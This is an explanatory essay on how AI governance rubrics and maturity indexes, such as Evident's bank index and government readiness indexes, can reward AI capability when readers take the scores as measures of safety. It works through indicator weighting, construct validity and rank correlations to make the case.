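# How AI governance rubrics can mistake capability maturity for safety maturity

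## What do AI governance rubrics measure, and how does safety differ from capability?

An AI governance rubric is any scheme that turns evidence about an organisation's AI practices into a score, grade, rank or level. Banks, governments, AI developers and individual AI models receive such scores. A high score sometimes reflects mainly that an organisation has a lot of AI and is good at using it, though readers commonly take it to mean that the organisation handles AI responsibly.

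In June 2026 The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported that two of the country's banks, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had ranked first and third in an index of "responsible artificial intelligence". The index's publisher, Evident (2026), calls it a benchmark of "AI maturity". Only 10% of the index's weight is for responsible AI, and that part measures how openly a bank reports its activities in the area.

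### From evidence to a score

The single items that a rubric scores are its indicators. "Publishes a whistleblowing policy" is one; "number of AI patents" is another. The people who build the rubric put all the indicators on a common scale, say 0 to 100, give each a weight, and add up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the organisation's value on the first indicator and w₁ is that indicator's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. This is by far the most common way of adding indicators together, according to the OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008).

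Weights in a summed index act as exchange rates between indicators, although they look like statements of importance. In Evident's index, talent carries 45% and responsible AI 10%, so one extra point on talent makes up for a loss of four and a half points on responsible AI. In the handbook's example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators ties with a country that scores 6 on all four. The European Commission and its partner therefore warn that a composite "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions". The OECD has also written that users easily and often misinterpret such indexes, because they cannot see how the builders calculated the number.

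Some rubrics assign a level and set minimum requirements for each one, so that strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), for example, grades released versions of AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and then acts through other software) from 0 to 7 stripes. The number of stripes depends on a weighted score, but no agent gets more than two until its safety behaviours have been observed in actual runs.

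Nearly every indicator is a proxy, something measured in place of the real target because it is easier to observe. For example, an outsider can check whether a bank has published a policy, but can't observe how the bank would handle a model failure that hasn't happened yet. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of personality and other traits that nobody can verify directly, and AI researchers have been slower to adopt it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

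Discriminant validity, the degree to which a score differs from measures of other things, is part of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains it using mathematics tests. If several tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same ability, they should give broadly similar results. But if they agree just as closely with tests of everything else, there is no reason to think that the ability they measure is mathematical reasoning.

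Capability is the main thing a safety score can measure by mistake. Suppose a ranking of companies by safety matched their ranking by AI budget. The safety ranking could still be right, since rich and skilled companies might really be safer. But the two rankings would also match if the indicators had measured money instead of safety. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ranking.

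### Four families of rubric

Naik and colleagues sort maturity schemes by whether they assess an organisation, a development process or a finished product. The same distinction helps separate the main kinds of governance rubric.

Maturity rankings compare whole organisations or governments. Evident's index compares banks, while *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compares governments using 38 indicators. These cover a country's AI policies, civil society engagement, and background conditions such as the rule of law and the affordability of devices. The index is unusual in that a country loses points if its government has deployed AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

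Ratings of AI labs grade the companies that develop and supply the models. The AI Pluralism Index, for instance, scores providers on criteria such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. The paper behind it, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), is separate from the review by Bean and colleagues, which has almost the same title. The index paper includes a check of the kind just described: the index's transparency scores should correlate with outside assessments of transparency but not overlap with them completely.

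Model safety benchmarks test the model rather than the organisation, using a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Naik and colleagues single out ST-WebAgentBench, which scores whether an agent completes its tasks while keeping to an organisation's policies. They also point out that any benchmark score measures only how one configuration did on one set of tasks, so it does not show whether the developers require approval for consequential actions or whether anyone could trace afterwards what the agent did.

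Finally, audits and certificates compare an organisation with a written standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, rather than with its rivals. Assessors also draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the framework's four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage.

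### Where "maturity" comes from

The term "maturity" came to AI from software engineering, and its meaning changed. In the 1980s the cost of the US Department of Defense's software was growing by about 12% a year, and software problems were disrupting weapons programmes' schedules. The Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US government, began working on these problems in November 1986. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) recount in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* that the government had asked for a method of assessing its software contractors.

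Watts Humphrey, who led the work, had a ladder ready. The management writer Philip Crosby had described five stages in the adoption of quality practices in the 1979 book *Quality is Free*, and Humphrey's team at IBM had adapted them to software. Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, published an early version for the Institute. By 1993 the levels looked like this:

| Level | Name | What the organisation does | What to expect of its process |
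|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Improvises; success depends on individuals | Unpredictable |
| 2 | Repeatable | Tracks cost, schedule and functionality, and can repeat earlier successes on similar projects | Disciplined |
| 3 | Defined | Documents a standard process, which every project adapts to its needs | Standard and consistent |
| 4 | Managed | Measures both process and product, and acts when the figures leave their limits | Predictable |
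| 5 | Optimizing | Uses the measurements to find weak points and prevent defects | Continuously improving |

Paulk and colleagues define the capability of a software process narrowly, as the range of results one can expect from following it. On this definition, a capable organisation is one whose next project will probably go much as planned. Capability in this sense has little to do with powerful technology. A firm at Level 1 may employ brilliant programmers and ship excellent products, but it stays at Level 1 because it can't count on having the same people for the next job.

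The Software Engineering Institute (1987) also separated technology from process in its guide to assessing contractors, written at the request of the US Air Force. The guide has one set of questions about process and another about tools and technology. Humphrey thought an organisation could probably make good use of advanced technology once it had reached Level 3. Before that, without a defined process, a new technology might even do "more harm than good".

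Recent AI maturity models still rank organizations by level, but they have changed what counts as moving up. MITRE, a non-profit corporation that helped the Institute with the original framework, now has an AI Maturity Model whose levels are Initial, Adopted, Defined, Managed and Optimized. "Adopted" replaces the original framework's second level, "Repeatable".

The Software Engineering Institute itself released a model with the consultancy Accenture after reviewing more than 100 earlier efforts. Risk and governance is one of the model's eight dimensions, and its levels run from "exploratory" to "future-ready" (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*). The CMMI Institute, which maintains the direct successor to the 1993 model, also has an AI version, and safety is one of its eight domains (ISACA, the CMMI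 Institute's parent body, *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*).

This isn't deceptive, since these models exist to help organisations get value from AI, and the Carnegie Mellon one has "adoption" in its name. The confusion starts when a reader takes "mature" to imply restraint and discipline, as it does in ordinary speech.

Even the original maturity model was poorly suited to ranking organisations by safety, because the results it dealt with were cost, schedule, functionality and quality. A Level 5 contractor could reliably deliver a system that harms people other than the customer. Whether moving up the levels reduced defects is a separate, empirical question. The Institute also found that users too often mistook its questionnaire, a tool for spotting weak points, for the model itself.

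Humphrey insisted that managers must not use process data to compare projects or individuals, because people stop supplying reliable figures once their own standing depends on them. According to *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), critics in the 1990s observed that organisations rarely have a single maturity level, because their departments work at different levels. All of these problems apply to publishing one rank for an entire bank.

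### Capability maturity and safety maturity

For today's AI rubrics, capability maturity means how advanced an organisation is at building, buying and using AI. Safety maturity is how reliably it finds, limits and responds to the harms its AI could cause, including by holding back a release.

A bank can have high capability maturity and low safety maturity. It might have several hundred machine-learning engineers, a partnership with a leading AI lab, and agents that approve payments, but keep no list of the models it runs. There might be nobody on the night shift with the authority to switch an agent off, and complaints about wrongly frozen accounts might go to a general inbox that no engineer reads.

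A small hospital might show the opposite pattern. It has bought a single program for reading X-rays and has almost no AI staff. Its doctors tested the program on their own past patients' records before using it. A radiologist checks every result and logs each disagreement. When an update made errors more frequent, the hospital stopped using the program until the supplier had fixed it. The hospital would still score near the bottom on a rubric that counts patents, specialists and published use cases.

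Milder versions of the bank's condition are easy to find. Government Technical Services Corporation, a contractor that took part in a pilot of the CMMI Institute's AI model, describes its own in ISACA's *Case Study*. Its teams were using AI effectively but often in isolation, tools were approved inconsistently, and no one was clearly responsible for the risks. After the assessment, the company appointed a chief AI officer and issued its first company-wide AI security policy. It advises other organizations not to confuse adoption with maturity.

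A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as a filter, an access limit or monitoring. The hospital has fewer safeguards than the bank could afford, but it also needs fewer because its one program does one thing under a doctor's supervision. The useful comparison is therefore between safety margins, meaning the safeguards an organisation has minus those that its systems' capability and use require. If the bank launches ten more payment agents without adding safeguards, its capability maturity rises while its safety margin shrinks.

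Technical capability can still support safety. Engineers who can build an agent can usually build a monitor for it, and a hospital with no technical staff would struggle to notice some faults in the systems it buys. But capability maturity and safety maturity may or may not rise together, and a rubric has to measure them separately to show whether they do.

Measuring governance activity does not establish safety either. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reviews the maturity models for AI agents and concludes that they record whether governance activities exist and how broadly organisations have adopted them. On such a measure, a review committee that has never refused a project can score as well as one that refuses dangerous projects.

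### Who relies on the scores

Buyers were the original audience, because the Defense Department wanted to know which contractors to trust, and they are still an obvious one. *Measuring What Matters* recommends that buyers set minimum thresholds using a cautious version of the score that allows for missing evidence.

Legislators have occasionally given a framework legal force. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground on which a defendant can escape liability. ISACA presents the CMMI Institute's model as an aid to AI investment decisions, the sort that reach a board, and as a way for regulators to verify compliance. Investors and insurers also have reason to want a single number, because they can seldom inspect a company's models themselves.

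Mistaking capability for safety harms each user of a rubric differently. A buyer must answer to its own customers for the faults of the system it bought. An investor overpays for a company with hidden liabilities, and an insurer charges that company too little, which tends to attract similar clients. A regulator inspects other companies instead.

A company's board may be in the worst position, because it both believes the score and acts on it. Directors who learn that their bank lags on "AI maturity" can improve its rank by hiring engineers and deploying more agents. That increases the harm the bank must be able to contain, but may not improve its ability to contain it. The hospital's directors would see their hospital lagging in a similar ranking, and might press staff to buy more AI than they can check.

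## How does capability get into a safety score?

A rubric can reward capability even if nobody intended it to. Ordinary choices about which indicators to include, how to treat missing evidence, and how to add up the results are usually enough to cause this.

Sometimes a rubric openly counts capability as part of the score. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates AI governance in 40 countries on four pillars, one of which is the country's level of AI development. The rationale is that governance should match development, but that calls for comparing the two, and a total adds them together. High-income countries average 48 on development, 71 on governance environment, 58 on governance instruments such as strategies and laws, and 43 on effectiveness. Middle-income countries average 24, 72, 38 and 46. A plain average of the four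 pillars gives high-income countries 55 and middle-income countries 45. Without the development pillar, the averages are about 57 and 52, so nearly half of the richer countries' lead disappears, and the rest comes entirely from governance instruments.

### Routes into the score

Most of the ways capability gets into a safety score are less obvious. One is through an indicator that capable organisations satisfy as well as careful ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). One indicator is whether a company runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. A company that runs one probably cares about the answer, but the trials also require scientists, participants and a budget, so a company that runs none may be careless or just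 small.

An indicator separates safety from capability only if capable but careless organisations tend to fail it. For example, a bank might have hundreds of engineers and published AI principles, but nobody on the night shift who is authorised to switch off an agent. It would pass "employs AI specialists" and "publishes AI principles" but fail "someone on every shift can stop an agent".

There is some reason to expect the easier kind of indicator to spread. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI risk management is drifting towards technical practices that suit large technology companies' workflows and specialists but do too little to reduce harm. The essay relies on a reading of laws and frameworks and on earlier scholarship, and does not measure harm. Still, its explanation that companies interpret new duties in ways that fit their existing routines and staff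 is plausible.

Wealth also affects safety scores through paperwork, because outside raters depend on documents and a company with a large compliance department produces more of them. Investors have already met this problem in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Larger companies had an advantage in the ASSET4 database, and Refinitiv, which provides its successor, said it had minimised this bias. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) tested the new database in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* and found that the bias remained. It had grown since 2019, according to *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary of their work by the investment firm Mirova.

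Large companies might behave better, but *Sustainability Matters*, a paper on similar biases in sustainability scores, points to a way they could score higher even if they don't. Larger companies can afford to disclose more, and many rating methods give higher scores to companies that disclose. AI rubrics that rely on published material can be biased in the same way.

Raters have good reason to give credit for disclosure, since outsiders can't check a practice that a company keeps private. The Future of Life Institute devotes one of its six domains to information sharing, which counts for a sixth of the overall grade because that grade is an average of the domains. One indicator in this domain is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and four of the nine companies did not. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because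 companies control what they disclose. A company that publishes a shutdown procedure gets credit for publishing it, even if its staff have never tried the procedure.

The choice of weights can favour capability too. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that giving more weight to reliable, widely available data can penalise whatever is harder to measure. In AI, the things outsiders can easily count, such as engineers, patents, partnerships and products, are mostly signs of capability. Evident, whose bank index measures "AI capability", prefers metrics that are precise and "responsive to direct action or investment". That preference suits a capability index, but in a safety index it would favour what a rich organisation can buy. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. It also can't assess how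 much companies spend on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this.

Equal weights don't solve this. If a rubric has six indicators about staff and technology and two about handling failures, staff and technology get three quarters of the total weight. The OECD also describes double counting, in which two closely correlated indicators give one quality twice the weight. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD adds that a high correlation does not prove double counting, since the two indicators may still capture different things. Someone has to examine what the indicators mean to tell whether they count the same quality twice.

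Averaging then lets strength in one area cancel weakness in another. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* subtracts points for unacceptable government uses of AI, but acknowledges that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well on other dimensions. The effect can be large when capability carries most of the weight, as it does in Evident's October 2026 ranking of 50 large banks. Capital One came first on talent and innovation, 40th on leadership and 18th on transparency about responsible AI, and finished second overall. CaixaBank came 16th on transparency but finished 40th overall.

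### Frontier partnerships

Scorecards and procurement rules often give credit for partnerships, benchmark results and fast adoption. All three can be evidence of safety, but only under certain conditions, and their presence alone doesn't show whether those conditions are met.

Partnerships with public and private organisations count towards the Dubai AI Seal, which the Government of Dubai introduced to certify "trusted AI companies". Assessors also look at an applicant's activities, its number of AI specialists, and its current and future projects. Technology companies need the seal to take part in the government's AI projects, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with first batch of companies*. DCAI's *Dubai AI Seal*, the scheme's own page, says the seal's six tiers reflect how much a company contributes to the economy.

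The seal is useful if it keeps out firms that only pretend to sell AI. But none of the criteria in the announcement concerns testing, safeguards or past failures, so a buyer who reads "trusted" as "safe" is assuming something the assessors did not check.

A bank's partnership with a leading AI lab mainly shows that the lab was willing to sell and the bank was able to pay. It may bring early access to new models and help from the lab's engineers, which let the bank do more with AI. The partnership is some evidence of safety if its terms help the bank catch and contain failures. For example, the terms might require the lab to give notice before it changes a model or to supply logs good enough to trace a wrong decision, or they might let the bank stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. A rubric could score those terms instead of the partner's name.

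Developers also partner with outsiders who test their models. These partnerships can provide some of the best safety evidence available, depending on the testers' access, pay and freedom to publish.

Access matters because a refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a tester has a week with the public version of a model and it refuses every request for help with a biological weapon, the model may still be able to help, and a determined attacker might get round the refusals. With more time and a version that has no refusal training, the tester has a much better chance of finding out.

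A tester who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes contracted "second-party" evaluators from independent third-party researchers, and urges developers to promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The Future of Life Institute now asks developers about each outside evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. Payment does not make a finding false, but it is one reason financial auditing, which companies also pay for, has rules on independence.

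A developer with a veto over publication can release the favourable reports and withhold the others, so the best evidence comes from a tester with deep access, no money from the developer and the right to publish whatever it finds. Even that tester can only establish what is wrong. If a developer learns of a serious flaw and releases the model anyway, its safety practice is poor, however good the testing was.

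### Benchmarking

A benchmark can measure safety more directly than a partnership because it can test for harmful behaviour. Four of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's "Current Harms" domain are sets of safety benchmarks. They test, among other things, whether a model resists misuse, refuses appropriately and stays honest under pressure.

The institute describes this domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes", but a benchmark measures how a model behaves in a test, whereas "outcomes" ordinarily means what happens to people. The institute recognises this gap, saying that benchmark performance should count as a floor and listing harms that standard tests miss, including self-harm and wrongful deaths associated with chatbots. The Knight essay suggests that one reason tests miss such harms is that long conversations can weaken a model's safety training. A benchmark of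 short exchanges would not detect this.

Merely publishing benchmark results means much less. Many well-known benchmarks test mathematics, programming or general knowledge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that evaluators in a discussion cited performance on public benchmarks as an example of an evaluation that does not always measure risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that published results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are more relevant, are rare for frontier models. An indicator such as "publishes benchmark results" will therefore mostly reward capability tests.

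Who sets the test also matters. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speech in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised how companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company that does this can choose tests it expects to pass and stop reporting those it has begun to fail.

A benchmark result is good safety evidence when it tests for the harm in question on the version of the system people will use, with the same instructions and tools. The pass mark should be set before anyone sees the result, and a failure should have consequences, such as a delayed release. A developer that can name a release it held back after a bad result has given better evidence than one that reports many high scores. A safety benchmark may still track general capability, for instance because a stronger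 model's better reading comprehension raises its score.

### Rapid adoption

An AI strategy memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, treats rapid adoption as a merit. The secretary orders officials to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must make this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. They will also report on deployment speed every month. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements not set by statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove blockers.

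The department does not present any of this as a measure of safety. The secretary accepts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. This strategic judgement about a military race may or may not be right. The passage on "responsible AI" calls instead for benchmarks of "model objectivity" and for contracts that allow any lawful use. Anyone who later cited the department's adoption figures as evidence of careful use would be misreading them.

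Adoption shows that an organisation can buy AI, connect it to its systems and get people to use it. Staff may use a tool because it helps them, or because a manager counts how often they log in.

Speed can contribute to safety. An organisation that updates quickly can close a known security hole quickly, and one that has practised installing new models may be better at removing a bad one. Wide use also reveals faults, provided somebody records them. If a firm quadruples its use of an agent while serious errors per thousand tasks fall by half, it has become better at controlling the agent, even though the total number of serious errors has doubled. An assessor who sees only the adoption figure cannot distinguish this firm from one that quadrupled its use and stopped counting errors.

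Adoption is also a flawed indicator because a safe decision can lower it. The small hospital that stopped using its X-ray program after a faulty update would have lost adoption points while it was handling the fault well.

### Two invented firms

The routes can work together in a rubric that looks harmless. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 10, and two firms score as follows.

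| Indicator | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a leading lab | 9 | 4 |
| Published benchmark results | 9 | 4 |
| Staff adoption of AI | 9 | 4 |
| Rehearsed incident response | 3 | 8 |
| Authority to stop a release | 3 | 8 |
| **Mean** | **6.6** | **5.6** |

Firm A ranks higher and has a better-known supplier, but Firm B is better prepared if an AI agent starts sending customers' records to the wrong people. Firm B's staff have practised for such an incident, and a manager there can halt the next version.

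Equal weighting favors capability here because three of the five indicators rise with money and technical skill, which gives capability 60% of the total weight. If the rubric's builders had treated those three as one indicator, Firm B would have led by 6.7 to 5. Averaging also lets Firm A's high marks offset its two low ones.

These numbers show only that such a reversal is possible. How common it would be depends on how much capability raises a rubric's scores and on whether capable organisations tend to be safe.

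### A simple model

Let C stand for an organisation's capability and S for its safety, both in standard units, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose for the moment that the two are independent, and that

score = aC + bS + error

Here a and b measure how strongly the score responds to capability and to safety. The error covers everything else, such as a rater's mistakes, and is independent of capability and safety. If a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and the error variance is 0.27, the variance of the score is 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.27 = 1, so the score correlates 0.8 with capability and 0.3 with safety. Differences in capability account for 64% of the variation in scores, and differences in safety for 9%.

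The publisher of this rubric could truthfully say that its scores correlate with safety, but they would give a buyer little help. If all the quantities are normally distributed and the buyer compares two randomly chosen organisations, the one with the higher score is safer about 60% of the time and more capable about 80% of the time. An organisation whose safety falls by one unit can also restore its score by gaining three eighths of a unit of capability.

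Defenders of such a rubric can reply that capability and safety are not independent in practice. Skilled engineers find faults that others miss, and rich companies can afford monitoring and outside tests. This is a serious objection to the model as it stands. To take it into account, let r be the correlation between C and S. The score's correlation with safety becomes

(b + ar) / √(1 + 2abr)

With a, b and the error variance unchanged, the results for three values of r are these:

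| Correlation between capability and safety (r) | Score's correlation with capability | Score's correlation with safety | Score's correlation with safety among equally capable organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

If r is 0.5, the same rubric correlates 0.63 with safety, which makes it a useful guide for a buyer who knows nothing else about the suppliers. But most of the improvement comes through capability. If b were 0, the score would contain no separate information about safety but would still correlate 0.42 with it. The buyer could do slightly better than that by ignoring the rubric and measuring capability accurately, which would give a correlation of 0.5.

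The reply doesn't help someone choosing between equally capable organisations, such as a regulator comparing the leading labs. Among equally capable organisations, the correlation is 0.45, slightly lower than when capability and safety are independent, because organisations with the same capability now differ less in safety.

The correlation could also be negative, for instance if competition pushes the most capable companies to release models early. Stanford HAI cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, but that trade-off occurs within individual AI models and is weak evidence about whole organisations. In this scoring model, if r is below −b/a, which is −0.375 here, safer organisations score lower on average.

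A positive correlation between the score and safeguards does not show that the safeguards are sufficient, since more capable systems need more of them. Suppose that S measures an organisation's safeguards and C its capability, that r is 0.5, and that each extra unit of capability requires one extra unit of safeguards. The safety margin is then S − C, plus a constant. The score still correlates 0.63 with the safeguards, but −0.22 with the margin. The correlation with the margin would be positive if each unit of capability required less than about 0.74 units of safeguards. With the one-for-one requirement, organisations near the top of the ranking would have more safeguards than those near the bottom but, on average, a thinner margin.

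## Do rankings of AI maturity say anything about safety?

Evident's bank index is a good test case because the company publishes its weights and every bank's rank on each part of the score. In the October 2026 edition, the four parts, which Evident calls pillars, are talent (45% of the weight), innovation (30%), leadership (15%) and "transparency of responsible AI activities" (10%). They are based on more than 70 indicators, all from public data.

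Talent covers AI staff, training and hiring. Innovation covers research, patents, open-source work and investments in AI companies. Leadership is largely about communication. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) write in *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index* that it measures how clearly a bank can talk about AI and its returns, and that 36 of the 50 chief executives had given an interview about AI that year. Leadership has one and a half times the weight of responsible AI. Mousavizadeh and Ayles describe all four pillars, including transparency, as ways for a bank to "turn AI spend into returns".

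A bank with full marks on the first three pillars and zero on transparency would score 90 out of 100. Such a bank might still take some care, because the talent pillar includes "model risk" staff, who check a bank's models for errors. But the pillar also includes the people who develop and implement AI, so a bank can make up for a shortage of checkers by hiring more developers.

The transparency pillar has four groups of indicators: responsible-AI leadership, content, innovation and talent. An earlier Evident analysis, which BetaNews' *Banks lack transparency over their use of AI* summarises, similarly looked for leadership roles, published ethical principles, collaborations and original research. In 2025 UBS and Lloyds tied for first on responsible-AI leadership, which Mousavizadeh and Ayles say means they had shared the most about their guardrails. None of these groups counts incidents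 or tests whether a guardrail works. An index that relies on public data could hardly include such tests, since banks rarely publish them.

Commitments and staff are also much more common than the records that would reveal a failure. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) cites a study of large companies' public disclosures. In 2022, 76% of the companies reported making AI ethics commitments, employing AI ethics staff or engaging in thought leadership. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log. Some companies probably keep a log without mentioning it. Even so, a rubric that counts principles and specialists gives credit for things that most large companies already report.

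### What the ranks show

If the responsible-AI pillar measured something separate from capability, banks might rank quite differently on it than on talent. Evident's table of ranks is enough to check this. The correlations below are calculated from that table and are not Evident's own figures.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same banks. For each bank, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it, then add up the squares. With n banks,

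ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for exactly opposite ones. For overall position and talent in 2026, the squared differences in rank add up to 1,698. With 50 banks, n(n² − 1) is 124,950, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,698)/124,950, or about 0.92.

Part of that figure is automatic, because the overall score includes the talent score. Even if the four pillars were uncorrelated and banks' scores varied equally on each, a pillar's correlation with the total would be its weight divided by 0.57, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

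| Pillar | Weight | Correlation with the total if pillars were unrelated | Actual rank correlation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Innovation | 30% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Leadership | 15% | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Transparency | 10% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The middle column is only a rough guide, because Evident publishes ranks here and the scores may vary more on some pillars than on others. Still, transparency follows the overall rank much more closely than leadership does, even though it has the smallest weight. The main reason is that banks that rank high on transparency also tend to rank high on the two heaviest pillars. Transparency's own tenth of the score is unlikely to explain the pattern.

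The correlation between transparency and talent is 0.69, and neither pillar contains the other. Seven of the ten highest-ranked banks on talent are also in the top ten on transparency, compared with about two expected by chance. The link has become stronger since the 2025 edition, when transparency correlated 0.61 with talent and 0.77 with overall position.

The ranks show that banks with more AI talent tend to report more about responsible AI. These banks may take more care, but the link could also come from the bias towards large organisations that publish more, or from double counting, since a bank that hires a fairness researcher could gain under both pillars. The ranks are consistent with all three explanations, and they don't show whether these banks' AI causes less harm.

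A correlation of 0.69 allows large exceptions. ING ranks 13th on talent and 33rd on transparency, and ABN AMRO ranks 24th and 49th. Scotiabank is 30th overall but 12th on transparency, while Citigroup is eighth overall and 19th on transparency. These two banks differed more on transparency a year earlier, when Scotiabank was 29th overall and seventh on transparency, and Citigroup was 12th and 30th. In both years, ranking the two by openness about responsible AI reverses their overall order.

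Transparency ranks also change quickly. Between the two editions, the average bank moved about seven places on transparency, compared with about three in the overall ranking. CaixaBank rose from 40th to 16th on transparency, and ANZ fell from 29th to 50th. These jumps may mean little, because if many banks have similar scores, a small change in score can move a bank many places. But a bank can publish a policy or appoint a head of responsible AI within a few months, while changing how well its staff catch and contain failures would normally take longer.

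Talent can change suddenly too. Capital One's AI team grew by 73% in the year before the 2025 edition, in large part because the bank had bought Discover, and it ranked first on talent. Buying a rival may bring in good engineers, but it also brings in the rival's models, which the buyer then has to list, check and maintain.

Deployment links the index to safety more directly. According to Mousavizadeh and Ayles, the ten banks with the most AI staff introduced nearly twice as many AI applications in 2025 as the others. Evident reports in the 2026 edition that deployment across the sector moved nearly three times faster than in previous years. More deployment requires more safeguards, but the index doesn't measure whether banks have added them.

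### Who changes the label

Evident says it publishes an index of AI maturity, and none of this is a defect in such an index. JPMorganChase (2025), the top-ranked bank, accurately announced that it led the world's largest banks in "AI maturity" and "AI adoption", and did not mention safety. Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026) also describes the ranking correctly, as one of AI adoption.

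The Emirati newspaper's "responsible artificial intelligence" index was Evident's ranking for the Middle East and Africa, which Evident lists as a regional edition of its "Banking AI Index". The new label also fit the results poorly. The National reported that Emirates NBD, the winner, ranked high on leadership, innovation and talent, while First Abu Dhabi Bank, which came third, stood out on transparency. If the newspaper had ranked the two banks on transparency, the pillar closest to its label, their order might have been reversed.

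Evident may have contributed to the confusion. Colin Gilbert, its vice president for intelligence, told the newspaper before publication that responsible AI was growing in importance for banks in the region. A reporter could easily take that as a description of the index. Evident covers responsible AI separately in its *Responsible AI Report*, which deals with AI controls, policy compliance, people and transparency.

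A ranking with a more suitable name would still need to be tested against safety outcomes. The consultancy Deloitte has built a "Trustworthy AI Governance Index" for banks, but the results it highlights are commercial. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) associates a ten-point increase in the score with an average "revenue growth uplift" of 10%, and better governance with broader AI deployment. These may be good reasons for a board to invest in governance, but a measure of capability alone could well show the same associations.

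The same publication also covers AI incidents, which are closer to a measure of safety. Financial services has more publicly reported AI incidents and hazards than any other industry, and Deloitte counts more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The total could have risen simply because banks were using more AI. Testing whether the index measures safety would require comparing banks' scores with their incidents per transaction, or per some other unit of exposure.

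### Government readiness

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks governments by AI maturity. The 2025 edition scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. It assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, according to a summary by the Lebanese bank Crédit Libanais.

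Three of the six pillars are forms of capability: infrastructure, adoption, and development and diffusion. If all six had equal weights, these three would make up half of a country's score. The governance pillar is closer to safety, but it concerns whether a government has clear principles for shaping how AI is developed and adopted. A welfare ministry could have good principles and still run a program that wrongly stops people's benefits.

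A country can also rise in this index while important weaknesses remain. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the country rose to 49th but scored low on infrastructure and resilience. India ranked 27th, and The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* attributes India's progress to measures that include new governance guidelines, plans for a national AI governance group, and nearly $1.3 billion for AI infrastructure over five years. All of these could help India use AI well, but only the governance measures are aimed at limiting AI's harms, and the rank alone doesn't show how much they contributed.

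Policy capacity and governance are two of the index's six pillars, so countries with more governance score higher by construction. CADE's summary, *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, takes the results to show that "governance matters more than technology alone", but the ranking can't show that governance improves anything outside the ranking. Showing that would require comparing countries' scores with a separate record of what their public systems did, such as how many benefit decisions courts overturned.

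### Maturity models that aim at responsibility

Some maturity models are meant to measure responsible practice. Microsoft's has five stages (Latent, Emerging, Developing, Realizing and Leading) and tracks progress in areas such as organisational foundations, teamwork across disciplines and responsible-AI practices. Dotan and colleagues point out that support from senior management comes at the last stage of this model.

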